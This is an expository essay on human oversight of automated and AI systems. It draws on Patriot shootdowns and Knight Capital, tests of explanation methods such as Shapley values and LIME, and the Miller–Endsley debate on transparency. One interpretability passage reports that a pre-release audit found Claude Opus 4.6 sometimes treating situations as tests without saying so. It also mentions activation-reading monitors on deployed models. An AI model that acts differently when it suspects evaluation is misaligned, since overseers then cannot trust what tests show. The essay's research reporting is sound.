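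The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, explains why trusting the computer was a bad policy in this war. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but only nine missiles arrived in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time. A crew can learn this before a war, but can hardly work it out within a minute of an alarm.

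After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted time for a second look before each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot's seeker found the F/A-18.

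The track was false, so information was poor here too, but the standby arrangement should have given someone the chance to discover the error. The officer either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would do, which makes this a mode error like those that surprise pilots. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an army board later held that there was enough evidence to have done so. Hawley calls that hindsight and argues that the crews did what the army had trained them to do. He also doubts that they ever knew for certain they had hit an aircraft.

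### Which limits can better design move?

Noticing a problem is probably the easiest step to improve. Knight could have replaced its 97 emails with one alarm, and displayed the account's $2 million limit next to the balance that had exceeded it. Operators can also be helped to read faster, though the experiments suggest this saves only a little time. Giving them less to read helps more. Nobody can follow 1,500 trades a second, but one person can watch an account's total position. This works only if the figure is current, and the operator would still miss a fault that leaves the total looking normal.

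Designers can reduce the time operators need to decide by making some decisions in advance, as a rule for disconnecting the router would have done. Crews can reduce it further by practising hard cases. Designers can also reduce the time operators need to act by giving them a single control that stops the system. That control must do what its name suggests, which "ready" did not.

The speed of outside events is harder to change. An incoming ballistic missile leaves a fixed amount of time to respond, and extra checks use up some of it. After the F/A-18 shooting, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific approval. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that. The units fired no more missiles in that war, but no more Iraqi missiles came either, so the rule was never tested against one. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to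 have more control, which makes sense for a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. In a mass attack, however, Hawley expects that operators would be overwhelmed if they had to be closely involved in each decision.

A display also cannot show what no sensor has detected. Even a perfect display in the Patriot cabin would have shown an aircraft that did not answer, unless someone had loaded the missing codes or connected the battery to other units' radar.

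A display also cannot remove the minimum time a person needs to take in and judge one thing. A machine that acts often enough will leave less than that time between actions, and it is usually easier for the owner to speed up the machine than the operator. If every action needs a person's judgement, the system has to run at the pace of its reviewers, a loss of speed that Bainbridge described. Otherwise some actions will take effect before anyone has looked at them, unless something faster than a person, such as an automatic trading halt, stops the system first.

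## What do methods for explaining AI models add?

Extra time helps an operator only if the system offers something readable, and a large learned model may not. Most current AI runs on neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers until it produces an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. If the coastguard's aid has learned to send the drone after dark, that rule is spread across many weights that also affect other decisions.

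The aid's developer can print every weight, but the largest models have trillions of them, and a person reading one a second would need about 32,000 years for each trillion. Reading them wouldn't help much either, since a single weight means little by itself. The National Academies committee compares explaining such a system to explaining how to ride a bicycle, which most riders cannot do.

Older AI was easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, worked from written rules and could list the ones it had applied. The committee reports that such lists increased users' trust in the system and insight into it, but often included the whole chain of reasoning when the user wanted only one step.

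### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A designer who wants an explainable aid can choose a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard that adds 20 points for cold water and 10 for a missing life jacket. The ship planner in Jose and colleagues' study is close to this, since it adds up penalties under seven headings. Alternatively, the designer can keep the network and explain its outputs with a separate method, an approach called post hoc explanation. Many of these methods change the network's inputs, record how the output changes, and summarise the pattern, without examining its inner workings.

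Suppose a learned model scores the urgency of each emergency call from 0 to 100, and the coastguard launches its lifeboat for any score above 35. The model gives a score of 60 to a call about a kayaker in cold water without a life jacket, and an officer wants to know why.

Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A popular version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. With warm water and a life jacket, the model would have given a score of 10. Cold water alone raises the score to 30, a missing life jacket alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 60. To divide the 50-point increase between the two facts, the method adds them in each possible order and averages the increase from each fact.

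| Order | Credit to cold water | Credit to missing life jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Missing life jacket first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The officer's display would therefore show 30 points for cold water and 20 for the missing life jacket. These correctly add up to 50, but they don't show how the model combines the two facts. Cold water alone adds 20 points, and a missing life jacket alone adds 10. The model adds the other 20 points only when both are true, and the Shapley method splits this interaction equally between the two inputs.

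A witness then rings to say that the kayaker was wearing a life jacket after all. Going by the display, the officer would subtract 20 points, get 40 and expect the model to recommend a launch. But the model would give 30, which is below the threshold. A different model that gave 10, 40, 30 and 60 in the same four cases would produce the same attribution, and for that model the officer's 40 would be right. The officer cannot tell from the attribution alone which kind of model is in use.

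Designers could list the interactions separately, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because 20 inputs can be present or absent in more than a million combinations, so software such as SHAP usually estimates them or uses shortcuts. A simpler attribution method for images covers one patch at a time and produces a heatmap of the patches that change the output most.

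A counterfactual example describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The display might read, "With a life jacket, the score would have been 30 and the lifeboat would not have launched." This gives the officer the correct figure, whereas the attribution was misleading. But warm water would also have prevented a launch, and with dozens of inputs there may be thousands of such examples. Software often picks the smallest change that would alter the result, which may not involve the input the officer doubts.

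A stand-in model is a simple, readable model that imitates the network. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of one case and gets the network's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. For a call where the water is at 12 degrees, the formula might add 3 points for each degree colder. If the network's score jumps when the water falls below 5 degrees, an officer who used the formula on a winter call would get the network's score badly wrong.

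### Tools for developers

A developer and an operator need different things from these methods. The developer might run an attribution method over 10,000 past calls, discover that the urgency model gives a lot of weight to which station logged the call, and retrain it. The officer sees one call at a time, cannot retrain the model, and has to decide whether that call's score is right.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight along similar lines. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, while others, such as developers, look for problems across many outputs and redesign the system. Gaube and colleagues suggest that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, but say that catching errors also depends on how easy the errors are to detect, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work.

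Researchers have mostly built and tested explanation methods with developers in mind. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* about methods for models that combine several kinds of data, such as photographs and text. Researchers judge those methods on how accurately they describe the model, and rarely test them with the people who would use the explanations.

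### Does the explanation match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. One way to test this is to change a factor the explanation lists as important. If the urgency model's score barely changes when the water gets warmer, an explanation that attributes 30 points to cold water is probably unfaithful.

Explanations of an AI model can look convincing without accurately describing how it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that feature attribution and several other methods can also produce plausible explanations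 of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin reasoned that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If a short decision tree agrees with the urgency model on 90 per cent of calls, its reasons cannot explain what the model did on the other 10 per cent, because they lead to a different result. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the data form a table of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, a simple model often does about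 as well as a complicated one.

That argument is much weaker for photographs, speech and ordinary language. A thermal image is a grid of brightness values, and no short list of rules about those values will reliably find a swimmer among waves. The best systems for such tasks are large networks, so insisting on a readable model would mean giving up much of what the system can do. The National Academies committee thinks the problem may ultimately be deciding when an unexplainable model is warranted.

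Readable models may also help operators less than expected. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that studies found no significant difference between people's decisions with readable models and with post hoc explanations. In one study it cites, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. Rudin's argument for readable models still applies to developers, auditors and courts, who have time to study a model and may have to defend it.

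### Do explanations help people catch errors?

By 2021 experiments had cast doubt on the idea. Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and helped no more than showing its confidence did. Buçinca and colleagues tried making people think first, for example by asking them to decide before they saw the AI's advice. This reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but it took more effort, and people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

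Reviews of multiple studies have been no more encouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Mishra and colleagues' own experiment shows why accuracy can hide the problem. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. All of them received advice from a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some also saw a written explanation. Some saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict.

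| Added to the display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Explanations increased the number of correct decisions, entirely because people accepted more of the right advice. People also rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, but that drop could easily be chance. Sensitivity (d′), roughly calculated from the averages, was 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, so people could barely tell good advice from bad either way. Those who saw the separate verdicts caught measurably fewer errors.

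Even the best group, which had both additions, was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, so participants would have done better by always following the advice. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. In a job like this, a company that wanted accurate prices might do better without the person, and explanations would not have helped a person kept there to catch errors.

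The separate verdicts had their effect only when they agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation and largely ignored disagreement. That would often be sensible, since two assessments based on different evidence are less likely to be wrong in the same way. But the researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not, and participants had no way to know this.

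Doctors have had similar trouble. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In the original study, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), the biased AI lowered accuracy by more, 11.3 points, when it gave no explanations. The explanations may therefore have helped slightly, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

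Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people attempted visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, then was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

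In a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations as helpful. They reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent), although an operator most needs help when the AI is wrong. But some said the explanations had let them spot errors in the AI's logic.

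Cohen and colleagues found one clear success. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with advice from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI would be right on six out of ten. Each participant saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three additions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
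|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the AI's explanations, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to score above the AI's 60 per cent, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The gains are far larger than those in the car experiment, but each group had only 20 people and each person saw only four wrong answers, so a few questions with unusually obvious flaws could explain much of the difference.

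In a separate experiment with 100 people, the same kind of written explanation did not help on visual puzzles. People who saw an explanation corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities, although the differences between displays fell just short of statistical significance. Whether written explanations help seems to depend on the task.

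### When checking is cheaper than doing

Fok and Weld think an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Imagine an AI that says whether a maze has a route through it. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, an AI that judges a hotel review to be fake might highlight the words that influenced it most, but those words don't let a reader check whether the review is fake.

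Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Highlighting a route made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the mazes were hard, but made no difference when the mazes were easy enough to solve with little effort. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, designers should make checking easier instead of blaming people for laziness.

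To save time, checking an AI's answer has to be more than slightly faster than doing the task by hand. As an invented example, suppose a person needs 60 seconds to solve a maze and 10 seconds to trace the route an AI has highlighted. If the route is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and the person then has to solve the maze after all, the average time is 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 seconds, less than half the time needed by hand. If tracing took 45 seconds, the average would be 63 seconds, and the person would do better to ignore the AI. Tracing saves time here only if it takes less than 42 seconds, which is the 60 seconds multiplied by the 70 per cent of routes that are right.

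The officer can apply the same test. "The boat has no thermal camera" is a reason the officer can confirm with a quick call to the harbour. "Darkness contributed 31 per cent" describes the model, so nobody at the harbour can say whether it makes the drone the right choice.

Fok and Weld support their view with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let the person check the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when the person saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without any explanation. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

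They placed Bansal's logic questions among the tasks where explanations did not allow checking. Cohen and colleagues found that people did not beat the AI's accuracy when given the expert-written explanations from that study, but did when given the AI's explanations. Perhaps the AI's explanations set out steps that readers could compare with the question. That would fit the theory, but almost any result would fit it if researchers decide afterwards what was easy to check. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how long people take to verify an explanation before testing whether it improves decisions.

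Letting people check an answer may not be enough either. The Western Australian displays let people compare the aid's calculation with the map, which is the kind of checking that Fok and Weld recommend, but participants still did not reject more of its wrong advice. When an aid is usually right, even an easy check rarely benefits the person doing it. In such cases, a rule like Buçinca's, which makes people commit to an answer first, could help if the employer will accept the extra time.

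Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions. If the highlighted route reaches the exit, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. The argument is persuasive for mazes, but it has two limits. First, a failed check doesn't always show that the answer is wrong, because a maze can have a way through even if the highlighted route is broken. Second, an officer who wants to predict what the aid will do on the next call needs to know how it really decides. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments on wrong explanations measured joint accuracy, not understanding, so they cannot show whether faithful explanations help people predict a model.

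### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network's internal parts do. They might look for the neurons (the small units that make up each layer) that become active when a text mentions the sea, then trace how those neurons affect the output. A complete account would be faithful because it would describe the network's computation itself.

The field's leading laboratories have become less hopeful of fully understanding neural networks soon. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly for this. It has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious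 reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

Translating a network's internal activity into text is going better. Lindsey reports that tools for this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The need for them is also growing, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to read.

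*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal state at a given moment, which is a long list of numbers, into text. One model writes a description of the list, and a second model reconstructs the list from that description. The two are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original, which is possible only if the description carries information about the list. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

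The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description might contain a false detail that the second model doesn't use, or wording that helps it rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. An auditor can spend days doing that before a model's release, but an operator usually doesn't have that much time during an incident.

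Some researchers still think fuller understanding is possible. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. In a well-known image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata argues that they misread such evidence, and now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis.

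Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, *Media Monitor* reports. Cammarata and Hilton may partly be measuring different things. Someone could know what each neuron responds to and still be far from knowing how millions of them together produced one recommendation, which is what an officer asking about the lifeboat needs to know.

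Individual neurons may still be useful for warning operators. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator who only needs a warning may therefore be better off with an ordinary classifier, even though it explains nothing about the model.

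## Can an explanation before or after the action support oversight?

Most methods for explaining an AI model explain an output that already exists. The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency from explanation by this timing. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, which supports situation awareness. An explanation describes the logic or factors behind an earlier action or recommendation, and mainly improves the operator's mental model. For example, the coastguard officer has display transparency if the screen shows that Drone 2 is turning north, and receives an explanation if told after the search that the drone turned north to avoid fog.

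The committee expects operators in fast-moving work to base their decisions mainly on displays, while explanations help them understand the system better next time. Where operators have time to read, it thinks displays and explanations can both affect the decision directly. The committee presents this as opinion, not an experimental finding.

### Is an explanation after the event too late?

The distinction suggests an argument against relying on explanations for oversight:

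1. To oversee an action in real time, a person must be able to change its outcome.
2. An explanation that the person reads after the outcome is fixed cannot change it.
3. So such an explanation cannot serve real-time oversight of that action.

The conclusion follows, and the second step is true almost by definition. But the argument covers only explanations that come after the outcome is fixed, which is easy to confuse with after the system has decided. Explanations nearly always come after the system has decided, and the outcome may then stay open for anything from less than a second to weeks.

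Suppose a model marks a shadow on a lung scan as probable cancer, and a doctor will decide tomorrow whether to order a biopsy. The explanation comes after the model's output but before the doctor's decision. The committee allows for this case, since it says explanations can accompany a recommended course of action before anyone decides on it. The quality of the explanation is more likely to be a problem for the doctor than its timing. The clinicians who diagnosed respiratory failure with a biased AI had its explanations in time and still did not recognise the bias.

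Suppose a bank's software freezes a customer's account at nine in the morning because it suspects fraud. An employee who reads the reason at eleven can lift the freeze, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment due at ten. The consequences of a freeze become fixed gradually, so an employee who reads the explanation late can still change those that aren't yet settled.

Once a missile defence system fires, an explanation gives the operator little chance to correct a mistake. Suppose the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, and its interceptor arrives ten seconds after launch. An explanation that comes after impact cannot help the people on board. With an earlier one, the operator might be able to abort the interceptor in flight, but would have to notice and read the explanation, decide what to do, and act within those ten seconds.

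The argument therefore applies fully to the interception, partly to the freeze and hardly at all to the scan. It also concerns one action at a time, while most operators oversee systems that act repeatedly, so an explanation of one action can arrive in time to prevent the next mistake. Suppose a faulty rule makes the bank's software wrongly freeze six accounts an hour. An employee who reviews the explanations once a day could find the fault after 144 wrong freezes, and one who reviews them every hour could find it after about six.

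A defender of the argument can correctly reply that a daily review oversees the system and not the individual freeze. This matters if the bank has promised that a person can stop any freeze before it does harm, because the bank cannot keep that promise with a daily review. Learning from one event also does not guarantee success in the next. Patriot commanders changed their procedure after the Tornado shootdown, but a unit then shot down the F/A-18 when an officer misunderstood what the new arrangement would do.

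### The cost of watching

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually cannot save people any mental effort if they have to be aware of everything it is doing and why. If the coastguard officer would need an hour to search the bay with a remote-controlled camera, a drone that searches by itself saves that hour only if the officer does not follow every turn it makes and the reason for it.

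In practice the loss may be worse, because organisations often automate work for operators who are already overloaded. When the officer attends to the drone's reasons, they have less attention for something else, such as the radio. Sometimes the information arrives late or not at all, as when a spacecraft is so far away that its signals take minutes or hours, or an enemy jams the link to a military drone.

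Most experiments on transparent displays seem to contradict Miller, since participants did not report a higher workload with fuller displays. Miller answers that researchers rarely tested people at moments of overload and often relied on coarse self-ratings. The nuclear start-up experiment gives him some support, because crews with the extra screens noticed less in the plant without reporting a higher workload.

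But students in the Western Australian experiments decided faster with the fuller display, apparently because it spared them some arithmetic. A display can demand less attention when it supplies something the operator would otherwise have to work out, and more when it adds something new to follow. Miller's argument is strong against showing operators everything, but weaker against showing them the one thing they are already trying to find out.

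### Agreeing on the plan beforehand

Miller's remedy is displaced transparency, which means giving the operator this information before or after the action, when there is time to absorb it. In his example, a supervisor plans a reconnaissance mission with a subordinate, who could be a person or a machine.

| Time since start | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| 0:00 to 1:00 | Fly to the search area |
| 1:00 to 2:00 | Search for a target |
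| At 2:00 | If there is a target, stay and monitor it for an hour. If not, fly to the exit point |

Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor has received no messages but knows roughly where the subordinate is (on the way to the search area), why it is going there (to search) and what it will do next (start searching in 15 minutes). The supervisor has information at all three levels of the SAT model without looking at a display.

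The plan also shortens messages. If the subordinate reports at 2:10 that it is monitoring, the supervisor can conclude that it found a target, because the plan allows no other reason to monitor. If a fuel leak then makes the plan impossible, both sides still know about the target, the approximate position and the range needed to get home, so the subordinate has to report only the leak.

Miller explains this with an idea from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who treat explanation as a way to reconcile two people's models of a situation. People don't usually ask for reasons when an action matches what they expected. A supervisor who asks "Why are you monitoring?" has probably missed the report of a target, so a reply of a few words is enough. An AI system that recites its whole chain of reasoning can't be this brief, because it doesn't account for what the listener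 already knows.

In the missile case, explanations given beforehand may be the only ones that can help. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Air Force system that proposes ways to stop small hostile drones. Under certain conditions the system may be authorized to act by itself, which can confuse operators who do not know those conditions. The rules depend partly on zones that people draw on a map around the base. An operator who learns the rules in training, and sees before a shift which zones permit automatic action, can object or change the settings while nothing is in the air.

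When a subordinate reports only deviations, however, silence may mean either that the mission is going to plan or that the subordinate has left the plan without being able to say so. Miller concedes that a supervisor who hears nothing may have a false picture. How far the supervisor can rely on silence depends on how reliably the system detects its own deviations. As an invented example, suppose 10 drone flights in 100 depart from the plan. If the drones report 8 of those 10, the officer hears nothing from 92 flights, of which 2 have departed from the plan, or about 1 in 46. If they report only 2 of the 10, the officer hears nothing from 98 flights, of which 8 have departed from the plan, or about 1 in 12. That is barely better than the 1 in 10 the officer would have assumed without any reporting.

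MCAS would have reported no deviation, because it was following its rule. The pilots could have learned from a briefing that MCAS existed and how to stop it, but not that the sensor would fail on that flight.

### What human teams show

Much of Miller's evidence comes from research on human teams. He cites a 1999 paper by Entin and Serfaty as evidence that high-performing teams often communicate less than poorly integrated ones, especially in critical work. Members who know each other's tasks can send information before anyone asks for it. Researchers call this implicit coordination, as opposed to explicit coordination by request and reply.

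The paper appears to draw on a US Navy experiment that Green (1994) describes in detail in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*. Teams of five defended a simulated warship in the Arabian Gulf against possible air attack. At the Naval Postgraduate School, two teams served as a control group, two were trained to adapt and coordinate under stress, and two received that training plus instruction in structuring information. Each team completed two scenarios before the training stage and two after it. Green concluded that the training was effective but found no conclusive effect of stress on performance, although the theory was about how teams cope with stress.

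The details of the experiment support Miller less strongly than its headline result does. During the scenarios, the experimenters prompted the officer in charge to share an assessment of the situation from time to time, so that the others needed to mention only what differed from it. These live assessments replaced many small messages with a few good ones, which supports a better display as much as an earlier briefing. Every scenario also began with a briefing, so the experiment could not show what briefing contributes.

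A long shared history is not always an advantage either. *Team coordination dynamics* reports an experiment in which researchers introduced unfamiliar obstacles into a team's task. Mixed teams, whose members had not worked together for long, adapted better than intact ones. This result counts somewhat against Miller's prediction that agreeing on a shared understanding beforehand will help people infer what a teammate is doing even in situations nobody foresaw.

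There is much more evidence on debriefing. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average session took about 18 minutes. They describe the gain as 25 per cent, which matches a rise in rank, not a rise of a quarter in performance itself. On a bell curve, the average person or team with debriefs would do better than about 75 per cent of those without, compared with 50 per cent if debriefs had no effect.

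Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefing at random, so some of the gain may have other causes. But a later and larger analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020), covered 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79. Looking back at an event seems to help people do better next time.

### Does the evidence transfer to machines?

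Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons from a specific event themselves, to learn, not to judge anyone. They excluded sessions where people only received feedback or listened to a coach. An operator reading a drone's list of reasons after a flight is closer to what they excluded. To make the session more like a debrief, the operator might predict what the drone did at each decision point, compare those predictions with the record, and find out why any differed.

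Debriefing research also seldom treats the machine as a member of the team. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* examined 91 studies and found that technology was common but usually served as an aid, most often during the task. The studies measured performance. Miller's theory depends on shared mental models being the reason debriefs work, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli list them as only one possible reason and leave the question to later research.

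Two officers also share a language, a profession and some idea of what a sensible person would do, so a short conversation can clear up any remaining misunderstandings. An operator may share none of this with a learned model, and the model's explanation may not reflect its actual reasons. Miller points out that human explanations have the same fault, and that people in group discussions can talk each other into accepting bad practice.

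Machines do have some advantages in a debrief. The drone's log can record exactly which way it turned and what its sensors registered, without the gaps of human memory. A developer who corrects a fault can send the correction to every drone of that type, whereas each human colleague has to learn the lesson separately.

The closest Miller comes to evidence from machines is an analytic experiment in which a robot predicted what a human operator would do. These predictions made the robot's decisions 44 to 75 per cent better at avoiding conflicts over resources. But oversight requires the operator to model the robot instead.

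### The case for more live display

In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, a talk to human factors researchers, Endsley (2019) reached the opposite conclusion from Miller. Developers may update a learned system every month, week or day, so Endsley argued that designers "can't just train once and be done" and must give operators live information about the system's state and limits.

This objection is strong against relying on a single training course but weaker against a briefing before every mission, which can include the latest update. The National Academies committee suggests research on quick ways to tell operators what has changed, using their previous understanding as a benchmark. The coastguard officer might read, "Since Tuesday, drones turn back with 30 per cent of their battery left, not 20," which takes a few seconds and could prevent a surprise.

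Someone has to know about the change to write that sentence. After retraining a neural network, a developer may have new test scores but no list of the situations in which it now behaves differently. If the system keeps learning during the mission, even that morning's briefing could be out of date. A live display of the drone's planned turning point would show the new behaviour even if nobody had described it. The officer would still have to look at the display and recognise that the turning point was unusual, which requires a mental model of the drone's usual behaviour.

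Miller's account better explains why practised teams say so little, how a supervisor can manage while the radio is jammed, and why extra screens might leave a crew noticing less. Endsley's better explains why an update or a broken sensor can still surprise well-briefed operators. The two positions overlap, since Miller keeps live reports of deviations and Endsley also wants continuing training for operators. They differ most on what to do when an operator has no attention to spare. Miller would provide the information before or after that moment, while Endsley would redesign the display so the operator can take it in.

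### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would give one group of operators a live display, a second group briefings and debriefings with only a basic display, and a third group both. Each group would face light and heavy workloads. Halfway through, the experimenters would change how the system behaves and tell only some of the briefed operators. They would then measure whether operators could predict the system's next action and whether operators stepped in when they should.

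If Miller is right, the briefed group should do better than the display group under heavy workload, at least while the system stays the same. If Endsley is right, the display group should do better after an unannounced change. Combining heavy workload with an unannounced change would be the most informative test, because each theory predicts that the other's remedy will fail there, and both remedies might.

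Barber and colleagues have proposed the closest design, for their counter-drone system. Its six groups differ in when they receive transparency information. Each group trains once and then repeats the other stages several times.

| Group | In training | Before the mission | During the mission | After the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
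| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |

Comparing groups 3 and 5 would show how much live information adds for people who already have everything else. If group 3 did as well as group 5 under pressure, that would be good evidence for Miller's view. But no group has only live information, so the design can't show whether a display could replace briefings. It also doesn't include an unannounced change in the system, which is central to Endsley's argument. And even group 3 would have a basic display, because operators need some live information about the task to do the job.

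Barber and colleagues' 2022 paper describes the plan but reports no results, and none seem to have appeared since. In 2018, Miller outlined a simpler test, in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms, but had not yet run it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues, in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications*, trained 30 teams before simulated drone missions with deliberate failures. However, they compared kinds of training with each other rather than comparing training with a live display, and a person played the "autonomous agent" on each team. For now, the evidence for choosing between Miller's and Endsley's positions is mostly indirect.

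### What later explanations are good for

People can use an explanation for several purposes even when it comes too late to affect the action it describes, and different purposes require different content. An operator who wants to learn how the system behaves needs explanations of a range of cases, including ordinary ones. If the coastguard officer hears reasons only after failures, they may come to expect failure far too often. An explanation can also raise trust when it shouldn't. The National Academies committee cites studies in which people relied more on automation after explanations that gave them no meaningful new information.

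Engineers who want to repair a system need to know the actual cause, so a faithful explanation matters more to them than a brief one. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by acting on the wrong explanation. A correct explanation the next day could not recover the money, but it could show why the firm had to remove the old function before switching the router on again.

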